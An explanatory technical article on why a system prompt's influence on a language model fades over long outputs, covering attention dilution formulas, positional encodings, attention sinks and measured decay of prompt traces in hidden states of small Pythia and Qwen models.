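# How a prompt's influence fades over a long generation by a language model

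## How a prompt acts on the text that follows it

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, or before any text a language model generates, to set how the model should behave. It might specify a language, a persona, an output format or a safety rule. Developers write it once and usually expect the model to follow it until the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested that assumption and found that chatbots followed their system prompts less closely over eight rounds of conversation, even though the full prompt was still part of the model's input. They call this decline instruction drift.

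Later work has looked for the fading inside the model at successive token positions. These measurements come from small open models, and some rest on a single preprint that nobody has replicated. Across these studies, "influence" can mean either a quantity inside the network or an effect visible in the output, and one can change without the other.

### One sequence, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. Instructions reach the model only through this sequence. The user's messages and the model's own output both continue the system prompt, with marker tokens to show where each part begins.

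Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector is always the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream, but the more common name is the hidden state. After the last layer, one more matrix and a normalising step turn the hidden state at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

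Most of the arithmetic in a layer treats each position on its own. Attention is what moves information from one token to another. A layer has several attention heads working side by side. In each head the token at position t produces a query vector qₜ, while every token j up to and including t supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The head scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in those proportions:

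sₜⱼ = qₜ · kⱼ / √d

aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sₜᵢ), with i running from 1 to t

output at t = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. A prompt token's influence at position t depends on its weight and its value vector. As the text grows, more tokens share the same total weight, and explanations of why a prompt's influence fades usually start from this fact.

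### Still in the window

Vaswani and colleagues blocked each position in the text-generating half of their model from attending to anything after it, and language models still use this mask. Later text therefore can't alter the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, so their keys and values are the same at the five-thousandth generated token as at the first. Serving software therefore stores them, and OpenAI's guide to prompt caching explains that the stored states let the model refer back to earlier tokens while it generates new ones. Earlier recurrent networks had to carry information through every position in between, whereas attention reaches any earlier token directly, however far back it is. As the text grows, the query changes and more tokens share the attention weight.

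Text is sometimes deleted from the context window, but that is separate from the fading of a prompt's influence. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the window as all the text a model can draw on while writing a response, including the response itself. The window holds up to a million tokens on the company's larger-window models, and a single request can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output. The system prompt counts toward the total, and earlier turns stay in the window in full. The prompt's share can be small from early on. In the simulated coding session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the prompt takes up 4,200 tokens of a 200,000-token window, about 2%.

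When a conversation outgrows the context window, its earlier parts can be truncated or summarised. A developer in the forum thread *Conversations API* quotes OpenAI's reference text, which says that automatic truncation drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. Truncation is off by default, and without it the request fails. Anthropic offers a service that summarises the earlier parts of a conversation, and the version described in OpenAI's *Compaction* returns a new window that carries key earlier state in fewer tokens.

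If truncation removes the system prompt, its keys and values are gone and no later token can attend to it. If a summary replaces it, the model works from the summary's wording. Either event largely explains why later output strays from the prompt. It is harder to explain why output strays while the prompt is intact. A deleted prompt can also keep influencing the output, because sentences written under it may remain in the window and shape later text.

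### Two routes to the next token

Write x for the prompt and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ for the tokens generated so far. The model's prediction is the conditional distribution

p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The prompt enters directly, as x. It also enters through y₁ … yₜ₋₁, because the model drew those tokens from distributions that themselves depended on x. Averaging over all the texts the model might have written brings out both entries:

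P(yₜ | x) = Σ p(y₁ … yₜ₋₁ | x) × p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every possible text of t − 1 tokens. If we replace x with another prompt x′ in the second factor only, the probabilities of the earlier texts stay the same, and any change in the prediction for a given text is the prompt's *influence given the text*. If we replace x in the first factor only, the probabilities of the earlier texts change, but the rule for continuing each text stays the same. The resulting change is the prompt's *influence through the text*. The two influences need not add up to the effect of replacing x in both factors, because the prompt's effect on the prediction can depend on the earlier text.

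At the first token, the model has not generated any text yet, so all of the prompt's influence is direct. Any influence the generated text carries later comes from the prompt's direct influence on the tokens sampled earlier. A prompt could therefore have a strong direct influence for fifty tokens and almost none afterwards, yet still determine the character of a whole essay.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, distinguishes two places that can hold information about the prompt. One is the generated text, which any observer could read. The other is the hidden state at the current position, which also draws on the prompt through attention. Only the hidden state is a memory inside the network. Continuation tokens have hidden states too, and these can absorb prompt information and pass it on to later tokens. This relay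 still counts as influence given the text, because it can differ between two prompts even when the continuation is word-for-word the same.

### "Answer only in French"

Suppose the system prompt is "answer only in French", the user asks for a story, and the model has written 500 tokens of French. Both the instruction and those 500 tokens could keep token 501 French. French prose nearly always continues in French in the text that models train on, so a model would probably give French words almost all the probability even if someone removed the instruction at that point. The instruction's influence given the text would then be close to zero, but its influence through the text would be very large, because without it the first 500 tokens might well have been English.

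An instruction to write in French may have little measured influence after 500 tokens of French because it is redundant, not because the model can no longer draw on it. If 500 tokens of English followed the same prompt, the instruction might make the next words more likely to be French, which would be a large influence. The prompt's influence at token 500 therefore depends on the text in between, and a single number doesn't fully describe it.

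An instruction to write in a particular language is unusually easy for a model to keep following, because every sentence it has written shows which language to use. But five hundred tokens about recipes contain no evidence of an instruction never to reveal a discount code, so when a user asks for the code, the model must rely on the prompt itself for that rule.

Xiang has some evidence on which features of a prompt the generated text can preserve. For three hand-written scenes, two small models (Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m) generated text freely from prompts that differed in one detail, in phrasing, in genre or in language. Xiang then used a simple classifier to identify which prompt had produced a short window of output. Around token 512, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre, but for language it was still right 81% of the time with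 Qwen and 84% with Pythia, where guessing gives 50%. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen runs per scene switched language along the way, mostly to Chinese. Three scenes are very few, but the pattern fits the argument that text preserves its language well but imperfectly.

### Holding the text fixed

When a model generates freely from two different prompts, it produces two different texts, so any difference between the runs at token 500 could come from the prompts or from the texts. With teacher forcing, the experimenter removes this ambiguity by feeding the model the same text after each prompt, token by token, and recording its hidden states or probabilities.

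In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 topics, all of them animals or pairs of animals, after the prompt "please write a poem about …". They recorded the probability of each sampled token, then fed the same tokens back after a reworded request ("I would like you to write a poem about …") and after a request to rate the poem. Token probabilities changed by an average of 0.010 under the rewording and 0.034 under the rating request. Since the poem was identical throughout, these changes reflect the prompt's influence given the text. The contrast was smaller with a wider set of prompts. Some pairs of ordinary requests differed by as much as 0.024, and the average ratio between the two kinds of change fell to about 1.8. The measure also covers only the sampled tokens, so it could miss changes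 in how a prompt distributes probability among the others.

The choice of fixed text matters. The poems came from one of the prompts under comparison, so they suit that prompt. Xiang instead used human-written passages from Wikipedia after pairs such as "It was raining in Paris today" and "It was snowing in Paris today". These passages favour neither prompt, but they change the subject abruptly, which might make a prompt's influence fade faster. In a preliminary run on the hand-written scenes, Xiang found nearly the same rate of fading when the model's own output served as the fixed text, which is some evidence that the change of subject did not speed up fading in these small models.

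Teacher forcing fixes the text the model continues from, so the prompt cannot affect later output by changing earlier output. A developer therefore cannot use teacher forcing alone to find out whether a chatbot will still be speaking French after an hour. Free generation can show this, but it measures the prompt's direct influence and its influence through the generated text together.

### Four measures of influence

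Researchers have used at least four quantities to say how much a prompt still matters:

1. *Attention share*, the fraction of a token's attention weight that falls on the prompt's tokens. In the notation above, it is the sum of aₜⱼ over all j in the prompt, for one head in one layer.
2. *Hidden-state difference*. Run the model on two prompts followed by the same text and subtract one hidden state from the other. Xiang calls the result the prompt offset.
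3. *Change in next-token probabilities*, which comes from the same set-up but compares the model's predictions, as Marklová and colleagues did.
4. *Behaviour*, meaning whether the output does what the prompt specified. For the prompt "Always reply in French", Li and colleagues ask the chatbot what it does in London as a tourist and take a language detector's confidence that the reply is French as the score.

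Attention contributes to the hidden state, which determines the probabilities of the next token, and sampling from those probabilities produces the model's behaviour. However, a change at one stage does not always produce a proportionate change at the next.

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector goes into the average, but it doesn't measure what the vector contains. Trained models often put heavy weight on a few tokens, typically the very first, that contribute little content. These tokens are called attention sinks. When a sink lies inside the prompt, the prompt's share of attention can stay high while little information specific to the prompt gets through. The share can also be low while later tokens relay information from the prompt. Xiang compared attention to the prompt with the actual fading of the prompt offset in Pythia-160m and found that attention predicted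 the fading only during a short stretch early in training.

How far apart two prompts' hidden states are is only loosely related to how much their predictions differ. If the text breaks off in the middle of a long word, the next token is nearly certain, and both prompts will yield the same prediction even if their hidden states are far apart. A large difference may also lie in directions that have little effect on the final matrix's output. But where two words are almost equally likely, a small difference in hidden states can change which one the model ranks first.

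Small differences in token probabilities can produce large differences in behaviour, because behaviour accumulates over many draws. Xiang gave two small chat models the system prompt "answer only in French" and had them write 2,048 tokens. The samples were French throughout 31% of the time with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 84% of the time with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The test forced every output to full length, so some of the late text was filler after the story had ended. If we assume, for simplicity, that every sample starts in French and that each token has the same small chance of leaving it, that chance is about 1 in 1,750 for the smaller model and 1 in 11,700 for the larger one. The difference between usually failing and usually succeeding is then roughly 0.0005 in probability per token. Rewording a request for a poem changed the average token's probability by twenty times as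 much.

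## How attention to the prompt thins as the text grows

As a text grows, each attention head divides the same total weight among more tokens, and the prompt's share falls. Researchers call this dilution. How quickly the share falls depends on how the head scores the prompt's tokens relative to the others.

### When every token gets the same weight

Suppose a head gives every token the same score. With P tokens in the prompt and t tokens after it, each token then has weight 1/(P + t), and the prompt's attention share is

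share = P / (P + t)

A 100-token prompt has 50% of the attention after 100 further tokens, 25% after 300 and 10% after 900. The share halves whenever the total length doubles, so each halving takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Going from 50% to 25% takes 200 tokens, and the next halving takes 400. Under exponential decay every halving would take the same number of tokens, so an attention share that follows this formula has no fixed half-life. The share falls by 90 percentage points over the first 900 tokens and by nine over the next 9,000.

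The prompt's share of attention depends only on the ratio of t to P. A 1,000-token prompt has half the attention after 1,000 more tokens and a tenth after 9,000. A longer prompt keeps a larger total share, but each instruction inside it gets less, since a ten-token rule receives 10/(P + t) of the weight. The count t includes everything after the prompt, whether the user, a software tool or the model wrote it.

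The assumption of equal scores fits an untrained network well, because random weights produce scores close to zero. Xiang measured how evenly heads spread their attention, on a scale where 1 means perfectly evenly. Pythia-160m scored at least 0.95 in every measured layer up to training step 128, and the first three layers of an untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B scored about 0.99. By step 512, Pythia's score had dropped to 0.65 in layer 3 and 0.54 in layer 12. Trained heads attend to some tokens more than others, so the formula needs another term.

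### How far a higher score can protect the prompt

Let every prompt token score g higher than every later token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so one prompt token now weighs as much as e^g later tokens:

share = P·e^g / (P·e^g + t)

This is the earlier formula with a longer prompt. A lead of g = 2 makes a 100-token prompt behave like one of 739 tokens. The prompt keeps half of the attention when P·e^g = t, or g = ln(t/P). For P = 100 and t = 100,000, g must be about 6.9, which gives each prompt token a thousand times the weight of a later one.

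| Share of a 100-token prompt | t = 100 | t = 900 | t = 10,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead (g = 0) | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| g = 2 | 88% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| g = 6.9 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The required lead grows by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, so a head that scores the prompt well above other text could keep most of its attention there for a whole conversation. But a fixed lead g only delays the decline, because the share falls as 1/t again once t is much larger than P·e^g. The lead has to keep growing with the text to hold the share steady.

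Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, a paper on controlling long texts with a short prefix, show that the conclusion still holds when scores vary from token to token. They divide the average exponentiated score over the prefix by the same average over all other tokens. If that ratio never exceeds some constant C, the prefix's share is at most C·P/(C·P + t), which shrinks as 1/t, however much individual scores vary.

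Xiang derives a limit of this kind from the architecture. Before a layer computes queries and keys, a normalising step rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. The weight matrices can stretch a vector of fixed length only so far, so every score lies between −B and B for some number B that depends on the trained weights but not on the text. The largest possible weight on one token arises when its own score is B and all the others are −B. With n tokens in view, that weight is at most e^B / (n·e^(−B)), or e^(2B)/n. Adding up the P tokens of the prompt gives

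share ≤ P·e^(2B) / (P + t)

The bound guarantees that the prompt's share of attention eventually goes to zero in any network of this type, but for trained networks it gives almost no information about when. The bound also holds with 2B replaced by the actual gap between the highest and lowest score at a given position. In Pythia-160m, the median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 after training. Since e^17 is about 24 million, a gap of 17 keeps the bound for a 100-token prompt above 100% until the text is more than two billion tokens long. In the deepest layers the gap reached at least 69, and the smallest weights were too small for the computer's number format.

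The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which every prompt token has the highest score in the range and every later token has the lowest. A single token with a very high score, or a few with very low ones, can greatly widen that range without changing how most of the text compares with the prompt. The ratio of averages that Yang and colleagues use is less sensitive to a few very low scores, but only measurement can show how large it is in a given model.

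### What the measurements show

Yang and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019. They put a prefix before an ordinary prompt to control either the sentiment of the text, with words such as "Very positive:", or its topic, with a sequence of 20 learned vectors. At each generation step t, they recorded the total attention on the prefix. This attention declined under all three control methods they tried, closely following a curve of the form C/(t + D), where D accounts for the lengths of the prefix and the prompt. Attention to the prefix also fell steadily in LLaMA-2 7B, in a test on reducing toxic language.

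The heads may still have weighted tokens unequally despite the good fit, because a prefix with a constant lead g produces a curve of exactly the same form, with larger values of C and D. The fits are evidence against a lead that grows with the length of the text, since that would flatten the curve. None of these texts went beyond 512 tokens, but that is more than a hundred times the length of a three- or four-token prefix, which makes them a severe test of dilution.

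Xiang followed the decline further, to 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, in the first block (layer) of a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the prompt's share of attention follows the dilution formula, multiplying that share by P + t gives a constant. Under equal weighting, the constant is P, roughly 30 for these prompts. The measured product stayed between 6 and 11 from token 64 onwards, so the prompt got well under half of an equal share, but its share fell at about the predicted rate over the whole range.

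Within that range the decline was uneven. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a quantity that falls as 1/t has a slope of −1. Xiang found slopes of −0.94, −0.42, −1.25, −1.38 and −0.64 over successive doublings of t from 64 to 2,048. They average about −0.93, and the share varied by roughly 30% either side of the 1/t curve. Measuring over only one doubling could therefore mislead, because attention to the prompt would seem to be collapsing between 512 and 1,024 tokens but levelling off over the next doubling. In the second block the product rose from 12 to 17 between tokens 128 and 2,048, so the share there fell slightly more slowly than 1/t.

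These results cover one layer or a few methods in small models, and they match 1/t only approximately. Still, the two studies used different architectures, prompts and kinds of text, and the results of both can be described without a lead that grows quickly with length.

### Distance from the prompt

The dilution formula depends only on the number of tokens. In most models, the scores also depend on position, so a token's weight can vary with how far away it is.

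Pythia and Qwen use rotary position encodings. These rotate each query and key by angles proportional to their positions, with a different speed of rotation for each pair of coordinates. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference in position survives. For a query and a key separated by n tokens, the score becomes a sum of waves:

score(n) = Σₘ rₘ · cos(θₘ·n + φₘ)

The speeds θₘ are fixed, while rₘ and φₘ depend on the contents of the two tokens. As the prompt recedes, the waves move in and out of step, so the score rises and falls. Xiang suggests that this causes the oscillation in Qwen's first block. The size of the oscillation is plausible, because a change of about 0.3 in the score is enough to change a small weight by 30%. But Xiang did not test the explanation or match the timing of the oscillation to the rotation speeds.

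The rotary formula doesn't force a head to favour nearby tokens, but training can produce heads that do. At training step 1,000, the first layer of Pythia-160m spread its attention almost evenly, with an evenness score of 0.98. By step 4,000 the score had dropped to 0.82 and the layer favoured recent text. At that point, the prompt's direct contribution fell at nearly the full 1/t rate over the first thousand tokens after the prompt. Equal weighting gives a gentler slope over that range, because t is not yet large compared with P.

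Other designs put recency in by hand. ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance. If the penalty is m per token and the scores are otherwise equal, summing the weights gives

share = e^(−mt) · (1 − e^(−mP)) / (1 − e^(−m(P + t)))

In an ALiBi head with a penalty of m = 0.01, a 100-token prompt has 27% of the attention after 100 tokens, 3% after 300 and less than 0.01% after 900. Without the penalty it would have 50%, 25% and 10%. Once the text is long, the prompt's share in this head has a half-life of ln 2 / m tokens, or about 69. The whole model has no single half-life because its heads use different penalties, and the content of the tokens can offset the penalty for a while.

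Sliding-window attention cuts off the prompt more abruptly. In a layer with a window of W tokens, each position can attend only to the W most recent ones. After W tokens of continuation, that layer gives the prompt no attention, and information about the prompt can reach new tokens only by relay through later positions or through layers without a window. Xiang excludes ALiBi and sliding windows from the bound because ALiBi's ever-growing penalty makes the scores unbounded and a window caps the number of visible tokens. A rate measured in one architecture therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

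### Sharpening the scores as the text grows

The prompt's lead in attention scores has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length to keep its share of attention steady. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed a change to softmax that makes every lead grow at this rate. According to Xiang, Nakanishi observed that attention flattens as the context gets longer and multiplied all the scores by s·ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a scaling factor.

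A lead of g then becomes g·s·ln n. Exponentiating it gives n^(sg), so the prompt's share is

share = P·n^(sg) / (P·n^(sg) + t)

If s·g is 0.5, a 100-token prompt in a text of 100,000 tokens gets 24% of the attention, compared with 0.1% if all tokens had equal weight. As the text grows, the prompt's share levels off when s·g is 1 and rises towards 100% when s·g is above 1. The multiplier increases the lead for longer texts, so the head doesn't need to learn a larger one.

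Xiang predicts that models with this kind of scaling will retain information about the prompt for longer. The bound no longer applies to them, since the scores can grow without limit, but the prediction is not a measured result. It also depends on the sign of g, because multiplying the scores enlarges every difference between them, including those that favour later text. Scalable-Softmax therefore keeps attention concentrated on whatever a head already scores highly, which may or may not be the prompt. If a head scores the user's latest message above the system prompt, the scaling makes the prompt's share of attention fall faster than it would under ordinary softmax.

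### Plateaus within replies and drops between them

The decline can also happen in steps rather than along a smooth 1/t curve. Li and colleagues followed 12 conversations between two copies of a chatbot and recorded the share of attention that one head of LLaMA2-7B (the eleventh in layer 24) gave to the system prompt. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot was writing a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They pointed out that equal weighting would instead give a smooth decline, regardless of where the speaker changed.

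Dilution alone would produce part of this pattern. If the text has N tokens when a reply starts and the reply adds m more, spreading attention equally over all tokens multiplies the prompt's share by N/(N + m). Late in a conversation, with N = 3,000 and m = 200, the share falls by only 6% of its value, which would look flat on a graph. Early on, with N = 100, the same reply should cut the share by two-thirds. A user's message should also reduce the share as much as a reply of the same length. Dilution therefore doesn't explain why the share stays flat during early replies, or why user messages reduce it much more than replies do.

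Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every positively weighted sum of its members. They assume that the vectors for the prompt's tokens lie close to a cone with few dimensions, and that each head's value and output matrices map vectors in the cone to other vectors in the cone. Softmax weights are always positive, so what attention adds at each layer stays within the cone, or within a slightly wider one. If the vector for the next token is close to the final hidden state, it lies in the cone too, and the same reasoning applies to every later token in the reply. The model doesn't generate the user's tokens, so their vectors can lie outside the cone and widen it. If the user's tokens are random, the cone almost certainly fills the whole space after a little more than 4D tokens, where D is the number of dimensions in a hidden state.

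For LLaMA2-70B, D is 8,192, so that guarantee requires about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's 4,096-token window. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real messages are not random and give another result for messages that add only some new dimensions. The proof also leaves out normalisation and the part of each layer that processes each position separately.

A more basic problem is that the argument concerns the directions of vectors, not attention weights. If the tokens of a reply lie in the same cone as the prompt, their keys should resemble the prompt's keys, and heads should give both similar scores. With similar scores, ordinary dilution would occur, and the prompt's share would fall as P/(P + t) during the reply. The cone argument may therefore explain why a chatbot's own words stay close in character to its prompt, but not why the prompt's share of attention would stay flat. Li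 and colleagues note that they compared only the cones and did not track how vectors are distributed inside them.

Other measurements also make it doubtful that the decline depends on who wrote the text. Li and colleagues treat an uninterrupted generation as equivalent to a single reply, so attention to the prompt should plateau during one. But in the uninterrupted GPT-2 generations that Yang and colleagues studied, attention to the prefix fell throughout. Xiang used human-written text and also found a decline close to 1/t. The comparison is indirect because the models and prompts differed, but the GPT-2 results do not fit a rule that a model's own text leaves the prompt's share of attention intact.

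The plateau seems more likely to be specific to the head that was measured. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, and the published plateau comes from one of them. The prompt's share of a head's attention can stay flat if the rest goes to a fixed number of tokens. For instance, a head might put 30% of its weight on the prompt and 70% on the last ten tokens, however long the text gets. A new speaker's message could still lower the prompt's share if it contains tokens that the head scores highly. This would reproduce plateaus and drops without any cone, though nobody has shown that the head in question works this way.

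A few such heads can coexist with a 1/t decline in the average, at least for a time. If 5% of heads held 30% of their attention on the prompt indefinitely, the average over all heads could never fall below 1.5%. Researchers could easily miss that floor in a fit over 512 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, it would be fifteen times the share that a 100-token prompt gets from equal weighting, and most of the remaining attention to the prompt would come from those few heads. To find out whether any heads behave this way, researchers would have to track every head of one model over long stretches of its own text and equally long stretches of text it didn't write.

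Training on human feedback changes how much attention the system prompt gets more than it changes how that attention declines. When Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, the chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of attention, but that share still declined over the conversation. A larger but roughly constant lead for the prompt would produce this result.

### Attention sinks and misleading weights

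The prompt's share of attention can also stay flat because of an attention sink. Softmax weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to the current position, and the sink takes up the spare weight. Xiang cites Barbero and colleagues (2025), who argue that sinks are useful because they keep a network from mixing information across tokens too thoroughly.

Suppose an attention head puts half of its weight on a sink at the start of a 100-token prompt and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining tokens. After 9,900 more tokens, the prompt's share is still just over 50%, but the 99 tokens that carry the instructions have only 0.5% between them. If the sink is instead a start-of-text marker before the prompt, the prompt's measured share is only about 0.5%. The two measurements differ by a factor of about a hundred only because the first counts the sink as part of the prompt.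 Li and colleagues' formula for the prompt's share sums from the first token, so a sink could account for some of their plateau if the measurement included it.

When two prompts start with the same token, that token has the same value vector under both, so a head's attention to it adds nothing to the difference between them. Delimiters inside a prompt, such as punctuation, can act the same way. But attention sinks don't seem to be the original cause of a prompt's fading influence. In Pythia-160m, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention up to training step 1,000, and its share rose to between 5% and 10% in most of the deeper layers only later. Xiang found that the prompt offset was already fading faster by step 512.

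Raw attention weights are a poor measure of information flow, for different reasons at different stages of training. In the untrained network, most of the difference between two prompts that reaches a position late in the text is relayed through intermediate positions, which attention to the prompt doesn't measure at all. In the trained network, sinks and delimiters take up much of the weight on the prompt. Weighting the attention by the size of the value vectors did not fix the measure. Xiang also tried adjusting each head so that its attention to a typical prompt token would stop declining. If attention were a reliable measure, this should have kept the prompt's trace in the hidden states steady, and early in training it nearly did. In the fully trained model, the adjustment never settled properly, and the trace grew with distance.

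## How fast the prompt's trace in the hidden states fades

Attention weights are a poor guide to how much prompt information reaches later tokens, so researchers have also compared the hidden states a model produces for the same text after two different prompts.

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), Chien, Zhang and Honey tested how long earlier text affects the hidden states of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, kept the later part of each and replaced the opening with passages from elsewhere in the novel. In the word-level network, the difference caused by changing the opening halved within three words of shared text for about 70% of the top-layer units (single coordinates of the network's state). About 13% took more than seven words, and a few units still differed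 clearly after more than twenty. A transformer can attend to the prompt directly, so the trace in its hidden states could last much longer.

### Two prompts followed by one text

Xiang applied the design to transformers, with far longer stretches of shared text. Write hₗ(x, c, t) for the hidden state after layer l at the t-th token of a continuation c that follows the prompt x. For a second prompt x′, the prompt offset is

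Δₗ(t; c) = hₗ(x′, c, t) − hₗ(x, c, t)

The offset is a vector with as many coordinates as the hidden state (2,048 in Pythia-1b). It is zero before the first layer because both runs start from the same token vectors at every position in the continuation. The first layer's attention then adds different vectors in the two runs, and later layers build on that difference.

The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts for each of four types of difference:

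- *One word*: a Wikipedia sentence and the same sentence with one content word replaced.
- *Paraphrase*: two sentences with roughly the same meaning.
- *Language*: an English sentence and its French translation.
- *Unrelated*: two Wikipedia sentences with nothing to do with each other.

The prompts averaged 26 to 32 tokens. Eight human-written Wikipedia passages followed each pair. The passages were 1,024 tokens long for Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b, and 2,048 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xiang also measured Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m on twenty hand-written scenes, with sixteen passages per scene.

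Single tokens give noisy readings, so Xiang averaged the offset over windows of 16 tokens. The windows ended at tokens 16, 32, 64 and so on, which spaces them evenly on a logarithmic axis. Labelling each window by its last token instead of its centre raised the fitted decay rates by 0.05 to 0.10, about as much as some of the differences between types of prompt.

### Why the spread between texts matters

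A hidden state depends on the text after the prompt as well as on the prompt itself. When the later text makes the state vary by much more than the offset between two prompts, it is hard to tell from one state which prompt was used. Even a tiny offset can be enough when that variation is small.

Xiang therefore measured both quantities on a common scale. Let σⱼ be the standard deviation of coordinate j across continuations in the first window. Then

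signal(t) = average over j of (mean of Δⱼ over continuations)² / σⱼ²

spread(t) = average over j of (variance of hⱼ over continuations) / σⱼ²

The signal captures only the part of the offset that is the same whatever text follows. Xiang fitted a power law to each quantity:

signal ∝ t^(−2α), spread ∝ t^(−2β)

The exponents include a factor of two because the signal and the spread are both squared quantities, so α describes how the offset itself shrinks. The prompt's readability from the state depends on the ratio of signal to spread, which changes as t^(−2(α − β)). If both shrank at the same rate, the prompt would stay equally readable even as the offset went to zero.

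In Pythia the spread hardly changed with position (β stayed within 0.08 of zero on the main prompt pairs), so α alone describes how quickly the prompt becomes unreadable. In untrained Qwen the spread grew slowly with position, so the prompt became harder to read somewhat faster than the rate given by α.

Averaging over only eight continuations inflates the squared signal. Suppose that, in one coordinate, the part of the offset common to all texts is 0.1 and the text-specific part has a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared signal should be 0.01, but squaring the average over eight texts gives, on average, 0.01 + 0.25/8, or about 0.04. This excess matters most late in the text, where the true signal is smallest, so it would make the decline look slower than it is. Xiang removed it by multiplying offsets from different continuations instead of squaring their average, because the text-specific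 parts then cancel on average. The hand-written scenes lack this correction, so the exponents from the main prompt pairs are more reliable.

### The measured rates

Each exponent in the table below is averaged over all four types of difference. The other columns show what fraction of the offset remains, given that exponent, as the distance from the prompt grows.

| Model and layer | α | 2× as far | 10× as far | 100× as far |
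|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.97 | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| Trained Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.66 | 63% | 22% | 5% |
| Trained Pythia-1b, layer 15 | 0.58 | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 27 | 0.55 | 68% | 28% | 8% |
| Untrained Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.36 | 78% | 44% | 19% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 23 | 0.18 | 88% | 66% | 44% |

In trained Pythia, α was between about 0.8 and 1 in the first two layers. It was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7 in the deeper layers of Pythia and of both trained Qwen models. At α = 0.6, a typical value for a deep layer, the offset shrinks to 66% of its size each time the distance from the prompt doubles, and to 25% each time the distance grows tenfold. If the same law held that far, an offset measured 100 tokens after the prompt would shrink to a quarter of its size at 1,000 tokens and to about 6% at 10,000.

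Dilution predicts the rate near 1 in the first layer. At that layer, the continuation tokens don't yet carry information from the prompt, so the offset can come only from direct attention to the prompt. In deeper layers, the continuation tokens also relay information from the prompt, which slows the decline.

Relay also accounts for most of the slow fading in untrained networks, where α fell from 0.73 in Pythia's first layer to about 0.35 in the last ones. Training makes the trace in deep layers fade faster. In Pythia-160m, α in layer 11 rose from 0.36 to 0.68 within the first 512 training steps (roughly a billion tokens) and ended at 0.66. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, after 512 tokens, a linear classifier could still detect a one-character change to the prompt in the untrained network's hidden states, but not in the trained network's.

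An untrained network's random weights average over earlier tokens almost indiscriminately. This preserves a trace of every token, but the network can't use it, so untrained networks don't have better memories than trained ones in any useful sense.

Part of the decline in trained models comes from changes in the offset's direction. The signal averages offsets over continuations before squaring, so offsets that point different ways after different texts partly cancel. Xiang also averaged the squared offsets, which prevents this cancellation. In untrained Pythia the two methods gave exponents within 0.01 of each other, so the offset pointed the same way whatever the text. In layers 6 to 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.58 to 0.67 for the signal but 0.52 to 0.57 for the average squared offset. Trained networks therefore retain somewhat more of the difference between prompts than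 α suggests, in a form that depends on the text. A fixed classifier can't easily detect that part, though later layers might use it.

### Small changes fade as fast as large ones

How much two prompts differ determines the initial size of the offset between them, but not how quickly it shrinks. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for two sentences with one word exchanged and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. Before training, the values were 0.37 and 0.35.

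If a developer could rewrite a prompt to double its initial effect on the hidden states, the effect would fade at the same rate but stay twice as large as the original prompt's at every later position. With α at 0.6, it would take about 3.2 times as many tokens (2 to the power 1/0.6) to fall to any given level. Nobody has tested this on actual instructions, and Xiang's prompts were ordinary sentences.

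Paraphrase offsets faded more slowly than the other types, with an exponent of 0.59 in the same layer of the trained model. The hand-written scenes showed a similar gap. Over a hundredfold increase in distance, a paraphrase offset would keep 6.6% of its size and a one-word offset 4.2%. Before training, the four types of difference had nearly the same exponents, so the gap must come from something the network learned. Xiang doesn't explain it. Although a paraphrase's trace fades more slowly, it isn't necessarily larger at any given point, because it may start out much smaller.

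In layer 11, the language offset faded with an exponent of 0.65, close to the 0.69 for a single changed word and within the measurement error. This is more surprising, because Xiang's classifier could still identify the prompt's language from freely generated text after 512 tokens. If a lasting trace in the hidden states were responsible, the language offset should fade unusually slowly. Since it doesn't, the generated text itself is more likely to carry the information about the prompt's language forward.

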